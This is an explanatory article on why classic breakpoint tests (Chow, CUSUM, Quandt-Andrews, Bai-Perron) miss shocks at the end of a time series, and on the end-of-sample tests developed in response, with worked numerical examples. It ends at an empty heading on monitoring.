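# Structural breaks and one-off shocks at the end of a time series: why breakpoint tests miss them and how forecasters adjust

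## Breaks, one-off shocks and the last observations of a series

A time series is a record of one quantity at successive dates, such as monthly visitor arrivals or yearly deaths. Forecasters use the record to estimate how the quantity usually behaves (its level, its trend, its seasonal swing, how fast it returns to normal after a disturbance) and project that behaviour past the last date for which they have data, called the forecast origin. When large, unusual changes occur just before the forecast origin, forecasters have only a few observations to help them decide whether the changes are a passing disturbance or the start of a new pattern.

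Wild and Passmore (2021), writing for New Zealand statistics teachers, give a clean example. A trend plus a repeating seasonal pattern reproduced the number of overseas visitors in the country almost perfectly from January 2010 to January 2020. Then the border closed and the numbers collapsed. A forecast from January 2020 missed all of this, as any projection of past patterns would have. The forecast from December 2020 is the more interesting failure, because by then the collapse was in the data. Wild and Passmore advise readers not to trust that forecast at all, since nobody knew whether or when the old pattern would return. (New Zealand's fruit and vegetable prices, over the same months, did nothing unusual, and the ordinary method worked fine on them.)

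### A simple model, and two ways to disturb it

The simplest model in which the past matters is the first-order autoregression:

$$y_t = \mu + \phi\,(y_{t-1}-\mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the long-run mean, $\phi$ (between 0 and 1) is the share of last period's gap from the mean that carries over into this period, and $\varepsilon_t$ is an unpredictable error that averages zero. If the mean is 100, $\phi$ is 0.7 and the series stands at 80, the forecast for the next period is 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 86. In general, the forecast $h$ periods after the forecast origin $T$ is $\mu + \phi^h(y_T-\mu)$, so it depends only on the estimated parameters and the final observation. Richer models in the ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) family spread the weight over more dates, but *Forecasting* (2020), a survey, notes that the largest weights still fall on observations near the forecast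 origin.

A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters. For example, the mean might drop from 100 to 80 and stay there, or a trend might steepen. In *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, Casini and Perron (2018) model breaks with a regression whose coefficients change at each break date and stay constant in between, which gives one more "regime" than there are breaks. Their theory assumes that every regime fills at least some fixed fraction of the sample. They say this is not restrictive in practice because the fraction can be small, and that is true for someone studying the series' history. But with 200 observations and a fraction of 5 percent, every regime must have at least ten observations, which rules out a break one or two dates before the forecast origin.

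A one-off shock leaves the parameters alone. The series departs from its usual behaviour and then comes back.

### The shapes of a disturbance

A disturbance can disappear the next month, last permanently or fall somewhere in between, and statisticians have named the common patterns. *Forecasting* traces the classification to Fox, who separated additive from innovational outliers in 1972. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, set out the four standard patterns in the form that much software still uses. The observed series equals an undisturbed series plus an effect that starts at size $\omega$ on some date and then follows a fixed pattern. The table shows each pattern $k$ periods after the disturbance begins, and adds a trend break, in which the slope changes by $\beta$ per period.

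| Shape | Effect after $k$ periods | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | $\omega$ when $k=0$, then 0 | A strike closes a factory for one month |
| Transitory change | $\omega\delta^k$, with $0<\delta<1$ | A food scare empties restaurants, and customers drift back |
| Level shift | $\omega$ for every $k$ | A new regulation permanently lowers a plant's output |
| Innovational outlier | $\omega\psi_k$; in the autoregression above, $\omega\phi^k$ | A cloudburst fills a reservoir, which drains at its usual rate |
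| Trend break | $\beta(k+1)$ | A town grows faster once a railway reaches it |

The number $\delta$ sets how quickly a transitory change fades. Chen and Liu recommend 0.7, at which about half the effect remains after two periods. López-de-Lacalle keeps this default in a current software package (*Detection of Outliers in Time Series*). Setting $\delta$ to 0 gives an additive outlier and setting it to 1 gives a level shift, so the three shapes differ only in how long the effect lasts.

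Unlike the other outlier types, the innovational outlier has an effect whose shape depends on the model. Let $\psi_k$ be the fraction of any ordinary error that remains in the series $k$ periods later. In the autoregression this is $\phi^k$, so an innovational outlier looks like a transitory change that fades at the series' own rate. But in a random walk, where $\phi$ equals 1 and errors accumulate without fading, the same outlier moves the level permanently. Chen and Liu describe other nonstationary models in which it produces an initial jump and a lasting shift of a different size. A permanent change of level therefore does not by itself prove a structural break, because in some series large errors have permanent effects even when every parameter stays the same.

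### One abnormal value at the forecast origin

For example, a series with no carry-over from one period to the next might stay at 100 for years and then fall to 80 on the last date. To fit one of the shapes, the forecaster adds a regressor to the model, which is a column of numbers, one per date, that traces the shape. Its estimated coefficient is the size $\omega$.

An additive outlier, a transitory change and a level shift on the last date all have the same column, which is zero everywhere except for a one at the end. The transitory change has not had time to fade, and the level shift's later ones would fall on dates that have not happened yet. All the shapes therefore give an estimate of −20 and fit the data equally well. Chen and Liu derive the general result that, at the last observation, the estimates for all four of their types equal the final residual, which makes the type "impossible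 to empirically distinguish". A longer history would not help, because the shapes differ only after the forecast origin. A trend break also has the same column if its first step falls on the last date.

The forecasts, on the other hand, are very different.

| Shape assumed | Last value | Next period | Two periods ahead | Three periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
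| Transitory change, $\delta=0.7$ | 80 | 86 | 90.2 | 93.1 |
| Level shift | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Trend break | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The columns differ once there is one more observation. Their last two entries are then (1, 0) for the additive outlier, (1, 0.7) for the transitory change, (1, 1) for the level shift and (1, 2) for the trend break, so one can begin to fit the data better than another.

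Statistical agencies have written this limit into their procedures for seasonal adjustment, the removal of recurring calendar patterns from published figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's adjustment program, X-13ARIMA-SEATS, does not test for a level shift or a transitory change at the final date if it is also testing for additive outliers there. Eurostat's *ESS guidelines on seasonal adjustment* (2015) treat a major economic change as an additive outlier when it first appears, and call for more observations before it is reclassified. Eurostat's *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) applied the same rule to the first crisis month or quarter, but warned that an additive outlier implicitly assumes the underlying trend is unaffected. Statisticians who expected the trend to move could enter a level shift immediately.

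This default does little harm in seasonal adjustment, because the adjusted figures include both the trend and the irregular movements, so the fall stays visible whichever label it gets. But a forecaster who uses the same default in effect predicts a full recovery by next month.

### Size and power

Describing how quickly further observations settle the matter requires two terms, size and power. A statistical test starts from a hypothesis, for instance that the fall to 80 was a level shift, and rejects it when the data differ too much from what it implies. The test's size is how often it rejects the hypothesis when the hypothesis is true; analysts usually aim for 5 percent. Its power is how often it rejects the hypothesis when a specified alternative is true instead.

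At the forecast origin, the data have exactly the same distribution under a level shift as under an additive outlier. Any test of one against the other therefore rejects equally often whichever is true, so its power equals its size.

Suppose one more value arrives and each observation carries independent noise with a known standard deviation of 5, so the fall of 20 was four standard deviations. If the level has shifted, the last two values differ only by noise, and a 5 percent test rejects a level shift when they differ by more than about 13.9. After an additive outlier, the expected rebound is 20 and the test rejects a level shift 81 percent of the time. After a transitory change, the expected rebound is only 6 and the power is 14 percent. Even a test designed for that exact rate of decay has only 31 percent power with three observations, including the one at the shock, and needs six to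 reach about 80 percent. Six observations take half a year to collect in monthly data, and real forecasters don't know the noise level, decay rate and shock date, as this example assumes.

Extra power also brings more false alarms. One of Chen and Liu's simulations placed an additive outlier of three standard deviations at observation 40 of 100 in a first-order autoregression. With a low threshold for declaring an outlier, their procedure identified its date and type in 89 percent of the series, but also wrongly flagged an average of 4.2 observations per series. With the highest threshold they tried, false alarms fell to 0.1 per series, but correct detection fell to 40 percent, even though there were sixty later observations to help classify the outlier.

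*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) points out that tests comparing the accuracy of rival forecasts lose power when instability lasts a very short time, even if it is very large. Such tests average over many dates, so a few extraordinary quarters make up a small part of the average.

### Whether something changed, and what to forecast

A better test for breaks would not be enough to ensure a good forecast. A forecaster can detect a break and still forecast badly, or miss one and still forecast well.

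Correctly detecting a break can make little difference to forecasts. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) describes a system that monitors electricity demand. On data from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, the system raised an alarm on 5 April 2020 and dated a drop of 3.89 gigawatts to 9 March. It raised a second alarm on 22 June and dated the recovery to 2 June. The alarms hardly changed forecast accuracy because the forecasting model already adjusted toward a new level of demand without them. They were useful for telling operators when demand had shifted and by how much.

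A forecaster who runs no test and leaves the model unadjusted implicitly assumes that the shock is an innovational outlier. In the autoregression with $\phi$ equal to 0.7, the standard forecast after a fall from 100 to 80 is 86, which is correct for an outlier of that kind. If the 80 was really an additive outlier, such as a recording error, the forecast is 14 too low. This helps explain why, according to *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (2020), additive outliers generally damage forecasts much more than innovational ones do.

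How much an outlier or level shift harms a forecast depends heavily on how close it is to the forecast origin. Ledolter, in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, found that an additive outlier barely moves the point forecasts unless it lies close to the forecast origin, but widens the prediction intervals wherever it falls, because it inflates the estimate of ordinary noise. The harm from a level shift also depends on the forecasting method. *SynForecast* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on artificial monthly series, each in two versions that were identical except for one level shift. A method that repeats the previous year's values lost accuracy only if the shift fell within the last seasonal cycle. A neural network that uses the latest 18 observations lost a lot of accuracy from shifts inside that window and hardly any from older ones. Exponential smoothing,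 fitted to the whole history, lost a little accuracy from any shift six or more months back, and handled a shift exactly six months back far better than the other two methods.

None of these methods solves the problem of a shift in the last observation. *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (2022), on automated forecasting in industry, lists safely separating anomalies from lasting changes among its unsolved problems. In *Forecasting time series with outliers*, Chen and Liu (1993) concluded that there may be too little information near the forecast origin to determine an outlier's type, and saw this as a justification for combining statistical forecasts with judgment.

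A forecaster using judgment can average across the possible shapes of a shock instead of picking one. Suppose the forecaster of the series that fell to 80 thinks an additive outlier and a level shift are equally likely. Ignoring noise, a forecast of either 100 or 80 has an even chance of being exactly right or missing by 20, so its root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) is about 14. A forecast of 90 misses by 10 in both cases, which makes it better by the usual measure, even though the series would not be at 90 under either hypothesis.

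## The classic breakpoint tests, 1960 to 1998, and why they miss late and short disruptions

Econometricians developed the standard tests for structural breaks between 1960 and 1998. The tests work well for lasting changes in the middle of a series, but they provide very little evidence to a forecaster trying to judge the shape of a shock at the end of one.

### Chow's test for a known date

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, asked whether $m$ additional observations belong to the same regression as the earlier ones. Suppose a series has $T$ observations, the model has $k$ coefficients, and the analyst suspects that something changed just before the last $m$ observations. The analyst fits the model to the whole series and adds up the squared residuals (the gaps between actual and fitted values), which gives $S$. Fitting the model separately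 to the observations before and after the suspected date gives two smaller sums, $S_1$ and $S_2$. Two separate fits always match the data at least as well as one, so what matters is whether the improvement is bigger than chance would produce:

$$F=\frac{(S-S_1-S_2)/k}{(S_1+S_2)/(T-2k)}$$

The numerator is the improvement per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise. If nothing changed, $F$ averages about 1. With one coefficient and a long series, a 5 percent test rejects stability when $F$ exceeds a critical value of 3.84.

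This version needs more observations than coefficients on each side of the date. With fewer, the second regression can fit its observations perfectly whether or not anything changed. Chow's predictive version therefore fits the model to the earlier observations only, and tests whether adding the last $m$ raises the sum of squared residuals by too much:

$$F=\frac{(S-S_1)/m}{S_1/(T-m-k)}$$

With a single new observation, this $F$ equals the squared t-ratio on an impulse dummy for that date (a t-ratio is an estimated coefficient divided by its standard error). The dummy makes the last residual zero, so the other coefficients and $S_1$ are the same as if the analyst had dropped the last observation.

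So one observation can be enough to reject the hypothesis of no change. If a series varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 5 for 99 periods and then falls to 80, $F$ is about 16. But shocks of different shapes look the same on the last date, so the rejection doesn't show whether the change will last.

With only one new observation, the critical value also depends on the error being normally distributed, because there is no averaging to make it approximately normal. *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003), which proposes a replacement, points out that Chow's test requires normal, independent errors and strictly exogenous regressors however long the series is. Strict exogeneity means that the regressors are unrelated to the errors at every date. This rules out autoregressions, whose regressors are past values of the series itself.

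According to the encyclopedia entry *Chow Test*, students in the 1960s found the original paper hard, and Franklin Fisher's 1970 restatement in terms of ordinary F tests made the method a standard tool. A more serious obstacle is that the analyst must choose the break date without looking at the data. Someone who picks a date because the series seems to jump there will get an $F$ above 3.84 much more than 5 percent of the time, even if nothing changed.

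### The CUSUM test

In 1975, Brown, Durbin and Evans proposed a test that doesn't require a break date to be chosen in advance. The analyst fits the model to the first few observations, forecasts the next one and records the error. The analyst then adds that observation to the sample, refits the model, and repeats the process to the end of the series. Each error is divided by its standard deviation to put them all on the same scale. The test, called CUSUM, tracks the cumulative sum of these scaled errors. While the coefficients are stable, the errors tend to cancel and the sum stays near zero. After a level shift, most errors have the same sign and the sum drifts away from zero. The test rejects stability if the sum crosses either of two straight lines, which spread apart as the sample goes on.

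For a model with only a mean, 100 observations and a 5 percent test, the lines start about 9 units from zero and finish about 28 units away. A level shift of one standard deviation that begins five observations before the end adds slightly less than 5 to the sum. A fall of four standard deviations on the last date adds about 4. Unless the sum happens to be near a line already, neither comes close to crossing. (One later remedy, the backward CUSUM, adds up the errors from the end of the sample instead.)

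### Searching over unknown dates

Quandt suggested in 1960 computing a Chow-type statistic at every candidate date and taking the largest. But the distribution of that maximum was unknown, and the largest of many $F$ statistics will often exceed 3.84 by chance when nothing has changed. Andrews derived the distribution in 1993, and the method became known as the Quandt-Andrews test. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests for breaks of unknown timing among three innovations that transformed applied time-series work.

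A test that searches more of the sample for a break requires stronger evidence to find one. The corrected table in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives a 5 percent critical value for one coefficient of 8.68 when the search covers the middle 70 percent of the sample, 9.11 for the middle 80 percent and 9.71 for the middle 90 percent.

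Analysts can also average the statistics over the candidate dates, or take an exponentially weighted average that emphasizes the large ones. Stata's *estat sbsingle*, the manual entry for a common software version of these tests, warns that tests using the maximum have much less power than those using the averages, but Casini and Perron prefer the maximum or the exponential version and consider the simple average inferior. In the manual's example, on the U.S. federal funds rate, the maximum rejects stability (p = 0.044) and the simple average does not (p = 0.147). The choice hardly matters for a late break, because all three leave out the same dates.

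### Several breaks

Bai and Perron extended the search to several breaks in 1998. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a number of breaks and a minimum segment length, expressed as a fraction of the sample.
2. For every permitted set of break dates, fit the model to each segment and add up the squared residuals. The set with the smallest total supplies the estimated dates.
3. Test whether the breaks improve the fit by more than chance would, and use further tests to choose how many to keep.

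A computer can carry out the second step efficiently by processing each possible segment once and then finding the best combination. With no minimum segment length, there are more than 650,000 ways to place three breaks in 160 quarters, but they all use the same 12,880 segments.

For the third step, the EViews software manual (*Background*) describes a sequential method that tests the whole sample for one break, splits the sample there if it finds one, and repeats the test on each piece. Casini and Perron warn that this method can stop too early. If a series leaves its old level and later returns to it, no single split fits the data well, so the first test may not detect a break. They recommend starting with a test of no breaks against any number of breaks up to a maximum, usually five.

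### What these tests do well

The tests work best when a lasting change has plenty of data on both sides. *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides by Hansen (2012), tests for a change in the error variance of a model of U.S. GDP growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic is 15.96, above the 1 percent critical value of 12.16. The best-fitting break date is in 1983, and the estimated variance falls from 14.8 before it to 4.9 after it. This break marks the start of the "Great Moderation", a long period of calmer growth.

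How precisely a test dates a break depends mainly on the size of the change. Under the usual theory, a 90 percent confidence interval for a shift in the mean of one standard deviation extends about eight observations either way, and for a shift of two standard deviations about two. Extra decades of data don't narrow it, since only observations near the break help to locate it. These intervals may also be too narrow. For the variance break, the usual method gives three quarters of 1983, while an alternative designed to be more reliable for small breaks gives late 1980 to late 1993. (Hansen isn't sure whether the alternative is too wide.)

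Even in mid-sample, critical values from large-sample theory can mislead. When Hansen tests all seven coefficients of the GDP growth model, the large-sample p-value is 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of a break. A bootstrap, which simulates the test on samples of the actual length, gives a p-value of 0.106.

### Too few observations

Suppose the mean of a series shifts by $d$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the average of the last $m$ observations and the average of the earlier $T-m$ has variance $\sigma^2/m+\sigma^2/(T-m)$. Dividing the squared shift by this variance gives the strength of the signal:

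$$\frac{d^2\,m\,(T-m)}{T\sigma^2}$$

On average, $F$ at the true date is about 1 plus this number. The table shows the chance that $F$ at the true date exceeds each critical value, for a shift of one standard deviation in a series of 100 observations, if $\sigma$ is known.

| Observations after the break | Signal | Chance of passing 3.84 (date known) | Chance of passing 8.68 (date unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
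| 50 | 25 | over 99% | 98% |
| 15 | 12.75 | 95% | 73% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 59% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 17% | 3% |

In the bottom two rows, the last column makes the test look better than it is, because a search that included those dates would need a critical value above 8.68.

Adding earlier data barely helps a test detect a late break. With five observations after the shift, the signal is 4.75 in a series of 100 and can never exceed 5, however far back the data go. A bigger shift is easier to detect. For a single final observation, a shift of about three standard deviations has an even chance of exceeding the critical value of 8.68, and a shift of ten gives a signal of 99. A shortage of data alone therefore doesn't explain why the tests miss a shock as large as a pandemic.

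### Trimming

The Quandt-Andrews test would miss a break near the end of the sample because it does not search the dates there. The usual rule excludes 15 percent of the dates at each end. In a sample of 160 quarters, that is 24 quarters, so the test cannot find a break in the last six years. In Stata's federal funds example, the data run to the end of 2010 but the last admissible break date is the third quarter of 2002, so the test could not have dated a break to the 2008 financial crisis.

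Trimming is partly practical, because a model needs a minimum number of observations on each side of the break, but the theory behind the critical values also requires it. $F$ at a date with $m$ observations remaining depends mostly on the average of those $m$ observations. When $m$ doubles, half the data in the average is new, so each doubling adds roughly one more opportunity for a large $F$ to arise by chance. Between 15 percent and half of the sample there are fewer than two doublings, whatever the sample's length. Between one observation and half the sample there are five or six doublings in a series of 100, about nine in a series of 1,000, and more in longer series. The largest $F$ therefore keeps growing with the length of the series even when nothing has changed, and no fixed critical value can hold the false alarm rate at 5 percent. Large-sample theory also fails to describe averages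 over very few observations, because they depend too much on the exact distribution of the errors, however long the series is.

In *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample*, Hidalgo and Seo get around this by raising the critical value as the sample size grows, so that the search can include almost every date. They compared their test with the older ones on simulated series of 100 observations in which the mean shifted by one standard deviation. The table gives the share of series in which each test rejected stability.

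| Observations after the break | Chow, date known | Largest statistic, 15% trimming | Largest statistic, no trimming | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 96% | 82% | 77% |
| 10 | 57% | 25% | 44% | 4% |
| 5 | 28% | 9% | 12% | 5% |
| 3 | 25% | 7% | 9% | 5% |

Dropping the trimming helps considerably when ten observations follow the break, but hardly at all when only five do, because the signal is then too weak for any search to detect. The known-date test does worse here than in the earlier table partly because it also allows a second coefficient to change. The theoretical critical values are also unreliable. On 100 observations with no break, the trimmed test rejected 28 percent of the time and the untrimmed test 10 percent, so Hidalgo and Seo used a bootstrap to bring both rates close to 5 percent before measuring power.

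The trimmed test still has some power against a break it cannot date. If the last 10 observations have shifted and the latest permitted split leaves 15, the average of those 15 moves by two-thirds of the shift, and the signal is 5.7 instead of 9. This dilution gets worse in longer series because 15 percent of the sample covers more observations. Hidalgo and Seo prove that the trimmed test fails to detect a shift of fixed size, even as the series grows without limit, if the number of observations after the shift grows more slowly than the square root of the sample size. For 160 quarters, the square root is about 13, or a little over three years. Their simulations also placed breaks almost exactly at the square-root distance from the end. As the series lengthened from 100 to 1,000 observations, the power of the known-date test rose from 57 percent to 100 percent. The trimmed test's power stayed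 between 25 and 31 percent.

### One-off shocks and the wrong alternative

The tests described so far are designed to detect a lasting shift. They are less suited to a one-off shock, which amounts to two breaks, one when the disruption starts and one when it ends. Bai and Perron's method can represent both breaks, but only if the disruption is at least as long as the minimum segment. If that minimum is 15 percent of a 160-quarter sample, the disruption would have to last at least six years.

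If a shock of $10\sigma$ occurs in the last of 100 quarters, the latest permitted split puts it in a segment of 15 observations, and the shock moves that segment's mean by only $0.67\sigma$. The other 14 observations are still at the old level, so the new mean fits the shock badly. The large residual nearly doubles the estimated noise variance, which is the denominator of $F$. On average, $F$ is then about 3.4, below the critical value of 8.68.

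*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* shows that the power of a related test, the Diebold-Mariano test, falls to zero as such a shock grows. The test compares two forecasters by taking the difference between their losses (such as squared errors) at each date and dividing the average difference by its standard error. Suppose the forecasters are equally good except on one of the $T$ dates, when the difference is a very large $D$. This raises the average by $D/T$. It also raises the estimated standard deviation of the differences to about $D/\sqrt{T}$, which makes the standard error of the average about $D/T$. The ratio therefore tends to 1, well below the critical value of about 2, and the test does not reject equal accuracy.

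The study's simulations used 80 forecasts per series and 10,000 repetitions. When one forecaster's information was four times as noisy (in variance) throughout, the Diebold-Mariano test rejected equal accuracy every time. When the extra noise affected only the last date, the rejection rate fell as the noise grew, from 5.2 percent for double the noise to 4.7 percent for four times and 3.4 percent for eight times. A version of the test that averages over a moving window did no better, with its rate falling from 4.4 to 2.1 percent. Andrews's end-of-sample test, which was built for short disruptions, rejected equal accuracy 67 percent of the time in the noisiest case.

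The study compared professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter U.S. nominal GDP growth with a naive forecast of zero growth. From 2000 to 2019, the professionals' RMSFE was 22 percent of the naive forecast's, and the Diebold-Mariano statistic was −7.27, strong evidence in their favour. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 lowered the ratio to 16 percent, a better relative performance, but the statistic shrank to −1.92, which is not significant at the 5 percent level. Even Andrews's test missed the disruption when the noise estimate included the 2020 quarters (a statistic of 0.21 against a critical value of 1.92). It detected the disruption when the estimate used only earlier data (3,060 against 3.6).

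The arithmetic is similar for breakpoint tests, because a large shock increases both the numerator and the denominator of $F$ in proportion to its square. In a model with only a mean, the largest $F$ therefore approaches a fixed limit as the shock grows. For a shock on the last date of a long series, with a fraction $\pi$ of the dates trimmed from each end, that limit is $(1-\pi)/\pi$.

| Trimmed at each end | Largest $F$ as the shock grows without limit | 5% critical value |
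|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7 | 8.68 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.11 |
| 5% | 19.0 | 9.71 |

The result carries over fully with the usual 15 percent trimming, so a large enough shock makes a rejection practically impossible. With 10 percent, the test statistic is close to the critical value. With 5 percent, the test rejects, but the rejection implies a new mean for the last 5 percent of the sample, which is the wrong conclusion about a single bad quarter.

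The choice of variance estimate also matters. Hansen recommends replacing $F$ with a Wald statistic, which can use separate noise estimates before and after each candidate date. With separate estimates, all the inflated variance falls on the short final segment, and the statistic tends to 1 whatever the trimming, as in the forecast comparisons.

When there is only one lasting shift, by contrast, Casini and Perron report that the power of the largest Wald statistic keeps rising with the size of the shift. CUSUM tests, and others that estimate the noise as if there were no break, can lose power even then, because a large shift inflates that estimate.

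A shock at the end can also hide an older break that the tests would otherwise find easily. Suppose the mean rises by $\sigma$ halfway through 100 quarters, which gives an $F$ of about 26 at the midpoint. If the series then falls by $20\sigma$ in the last quarter alone, $F$ at the midpoint drops to about 2, because the fall cancels part of the rise in the second-half average and multiplies the estimated variance by about five.

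## Tests built for the last few observations, 1996 to 2021

Large-sample theory cannot supply reliable critical values for testing whether a series changed one or two dates before its end. In response, some econometricians used a series' own history to judge how unusual its last few values were, and others designed procedures for monitoring a series as each new value arrives.

### Judging the last values by the earlier ones

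The test that Andrews published in 2003 uses the history. It holds the number of late observations, $m$, fixed (at one, if necessary), and its theory lets only the earlier part of the series grow. For one late observation and a model with only a mean, the test works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean of the whole series from the last value and square the result.
2. For each earlier date, subtract the mean of the other earlier values and square the result.
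3. Reject stability at the 5 percent level if the number from step 1 exceeds the 95th percentile of the numbers from step 2.

For the series that varied around 100 with a standard deviation of 5 for 99 periods and then fell to 80, the last squared gap from the mean is about 392. If the earlier errors were normal, the 95th percentile of their squares is near 3.84 × 25 = 96, the same cut-off that Chow's test would use, so the test rejects. But if one earlier value in ten had been 25 away from the mean, the percentile would be about 625 and the test would not reject. The analyst doesn't need to know the shape of the error distribution, because the test estimates it from the earlier observations.

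To test the last $m$ observations together, the analyst combines their residuals into one number, such as the sum of their squares or the square of their sum. The critical value comes from computing the same number for every block of $m$ consecutive earlier observations. Correlation between neighbouring errors then distorts the test little, because the earlier blocks have the same correlation as the last one. Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2016), in *Tests for an End-of-Sample Bubble in Financial Time Series*, adapted the method to detect runaway asset prices and found that correlated errors hardly changed its rate of false alarms.

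The method therefore drops Chow's requirements of normal, independent errors and strictly exogenous regressors, so it can handle autoregressions. Andrews also extends it to nonlinear models and to estimation by instrumental variables. It still requires the series to be strictly stationary and ergodic when nothing has changed. Roughly, a run of observations must have the same distribution whenever it occurs, and it must be possible to learn that distribution from a long enough history. A series that became more volatile five years ago fails this condition. Most of its comparison blocks come from calmer times, so the test rejects too often. Astill and colleagues deal with such changes by dividing each block's statistic by a measure of the noise in that block.

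### Forty quarters of history

Suppose a forecaster has 40 quarters of history followed by two odd-looking ones. A two-quarter window fits into the history in 40 − 2 + 1 = 39 positions. The critical value is the 95th percentile of the values from these 39 blocks, which is the second largest. If nothing has changed and the last block is interchangeable with the 39 earlier ones, its value exceeds the critical value 2 times in 40, or exactly 5 percent of the time.

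A 1 percent test isn't possible with 39 earlier blocks. The strictest possible cut-off is the largest of their 39 values, which the last block exceeds by chance 1 time in 40, or 2.5 percent of the time. A 1 percent test needs 99 earlier blocks, and therefore 100 quarters, or 25 years, of history. A bigger shock doesn't help, because shocks of five and fifty standard deviations give the same p-value if both exceed the largest earlier value.

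The blocks also overlap. Most past quarters belong to two blocks, so a single terrible quarter years ago can make both of its blocks rank highest, and the test then rejects only if the new shock is worse than the old one. Astill and colleagues point out that a few past episodes make no difference as the history grows without limit, because the share of blocks they affect shrinks to zero. But when there are only 39 blocks, two affected blocks make up about 5 percent of the total.

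The forecaster also has to choose $m$. If the change began before the chosen window, some of the comparison blocks contain it too, which raises the cut-off. The simulations in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* applied the test to the last of 80 dates. The test rejected equal accuracy in 43 percent of the series when one forecaster's information was four times as noisy on that date alone, but in only 15 percent when the extra noise covered the last 20 dates.

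For $m$ greater than one, Andrews proposed weighting the late residuals to allow for the correlation between them, and estimating that correlation from the whole sample, including the late observations. A large shock distorts this estimate, as in the GDP comparison. In simulations with a disruption on the last three of 80 dates, the power of this version fell from 78 to 72 percent as the shock grew, while the power of a version that estimated the correlation from only the earlier dates rose from 94 to 99 percent. Leaving out the weights worked just as well as the second version, at least with the mild correlation in those simulations.

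### Series that wander together

Many economic series, such as prices and exchange rates, wander without returning to a fixed mean, which violates the stationarity condition. Some wander together, so that a particular combination of them is stationary. Econometricians call such series cointegrated. Andrews and Kim (2003), in *End-of-Sample Cointegration Breakdown Tests*, extended the block method to cases where this relation fails near the end of the sample, either because the combination has changed or because the gap between the series has started to wander too.

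Andrews and Kim propose two statistics. The first is the sum of the squared late residuals. The second adds up the residuals backwards from the last date, squares each running total and sums the squares. Three late residuals of 1, 1 and 1 have running totals of 1, 2 and 3, so the second statistic is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Residuals of 1, −1 and 1 have running totals of 1, 0 and 1, so it is 2. The first statistic is 3 in both cases. The second therefore responds more strongly to residuals that keep the same sign, as they tend to do once they have begun to wander. Andrews and Kim illustrate the tests on the Asian financial crisis of 1997, looking for a breakdown of interest rate parity, which ties the difference between two countries' interest rates to the exchange rate between their currencies.

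The bubble test by Astill and colleagues is related to the second statistic. It is one-sided, testing only for upward explosions, and gives the most weight to the latest price changes. In their simulations of bubbles that were only two observations old, it had much more power than a standard bubble test whose theory assumes that the bubble fills a fixed share of the sample.

### Whether a longer series helps

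The end-of-sample test is not consistent, meaning that its power against a given change need not approach 100 percent as the sample grows. A longer history gives a more precise estimate of the critical value but, as with Chow's test, adds almost nothing to the evidence of a change, which comes from the $m$ late observations.

McCracken (2012), in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, argues that older tests can be consistent for late breaks after all. He considers breaks in a regression's intercept and lets the number of observations after the break, $P_B$, grow with the sample, though more slowly. $P$ is the number of observations after the date that the analyst tests.

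If the analyst tests a date before the actual break, only $P_B$ of the $P$ later observations have shifted, which dilutes the signal as trimming does. For a shift $d$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, its strength is roughly

$$\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{P_B^2}{P}$$

The signal grows without limit only if $P_B$ grows faster than the square root of $P$. When the tested date is a fixed fraction of the sample from the end, $P$ is proportional to the sample size, so $P_B$ must grow faster than the square root of the sample size, the same threshold Hidalgo and Seo found for trimmed tests. If the analyst tests a date at or after the break, all $P$ observations have shifted, and the signal grows as long as $P$ does. The best date to test is the true break date, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

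These results cover Chow's test and a predictive test, which checks whether the average one-step forecast error after the tested date differs from zero. The standard critical values are right only if the errors are also unpredictable from past data and the regressors are stationary when nothing has changed.

McCracken's simulations illustrate consistency in practice. The table gives the power of Chow's test when the intercept rises by one standard deviation of the error and the analyst places the split correctly.

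| Length of series | Late observations tested | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 29.5% |
| 800 | 2 | 27.6% |
| 800 | 4 | 50.5% |
| 3,200 | 8 | 80.5% |

The first two rows are nearly identical, so the 600 extra observations of history added almost no power. Power rises in the lower rows because they have more late observations. The inconsistency and consistency results are therefore compatible, since they rest on different definitions of "the end of the sample" as the sample grows. A forecaster with only two new observations has the same data under either definition.

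The simulations also favour Chow's test by using normal errors, which the test requires when so few observations follow the possible break. Even so, the predictive test on the last two of 200 observations rejected stability 30 percent of the time when nothing had changed.

Analysts who suspect a late break but can't date it have to search across possible dates. Busetti (2012), in *On detecting end-of-sample instabilities*, studied tests that either allow only break dates in the last part of the sample or give later dates more weight. He applied both approaches to Wald tests for a single shift and to tests for coefficients that drift a little in every period. The drift tests generally performed better when the break came late at an unknown date, even when the change was a single shift. Busetti illustrated the methods by looking for structural changes around the Great Recession of 2008 and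 2009.

### Monitoring a series as data arrive

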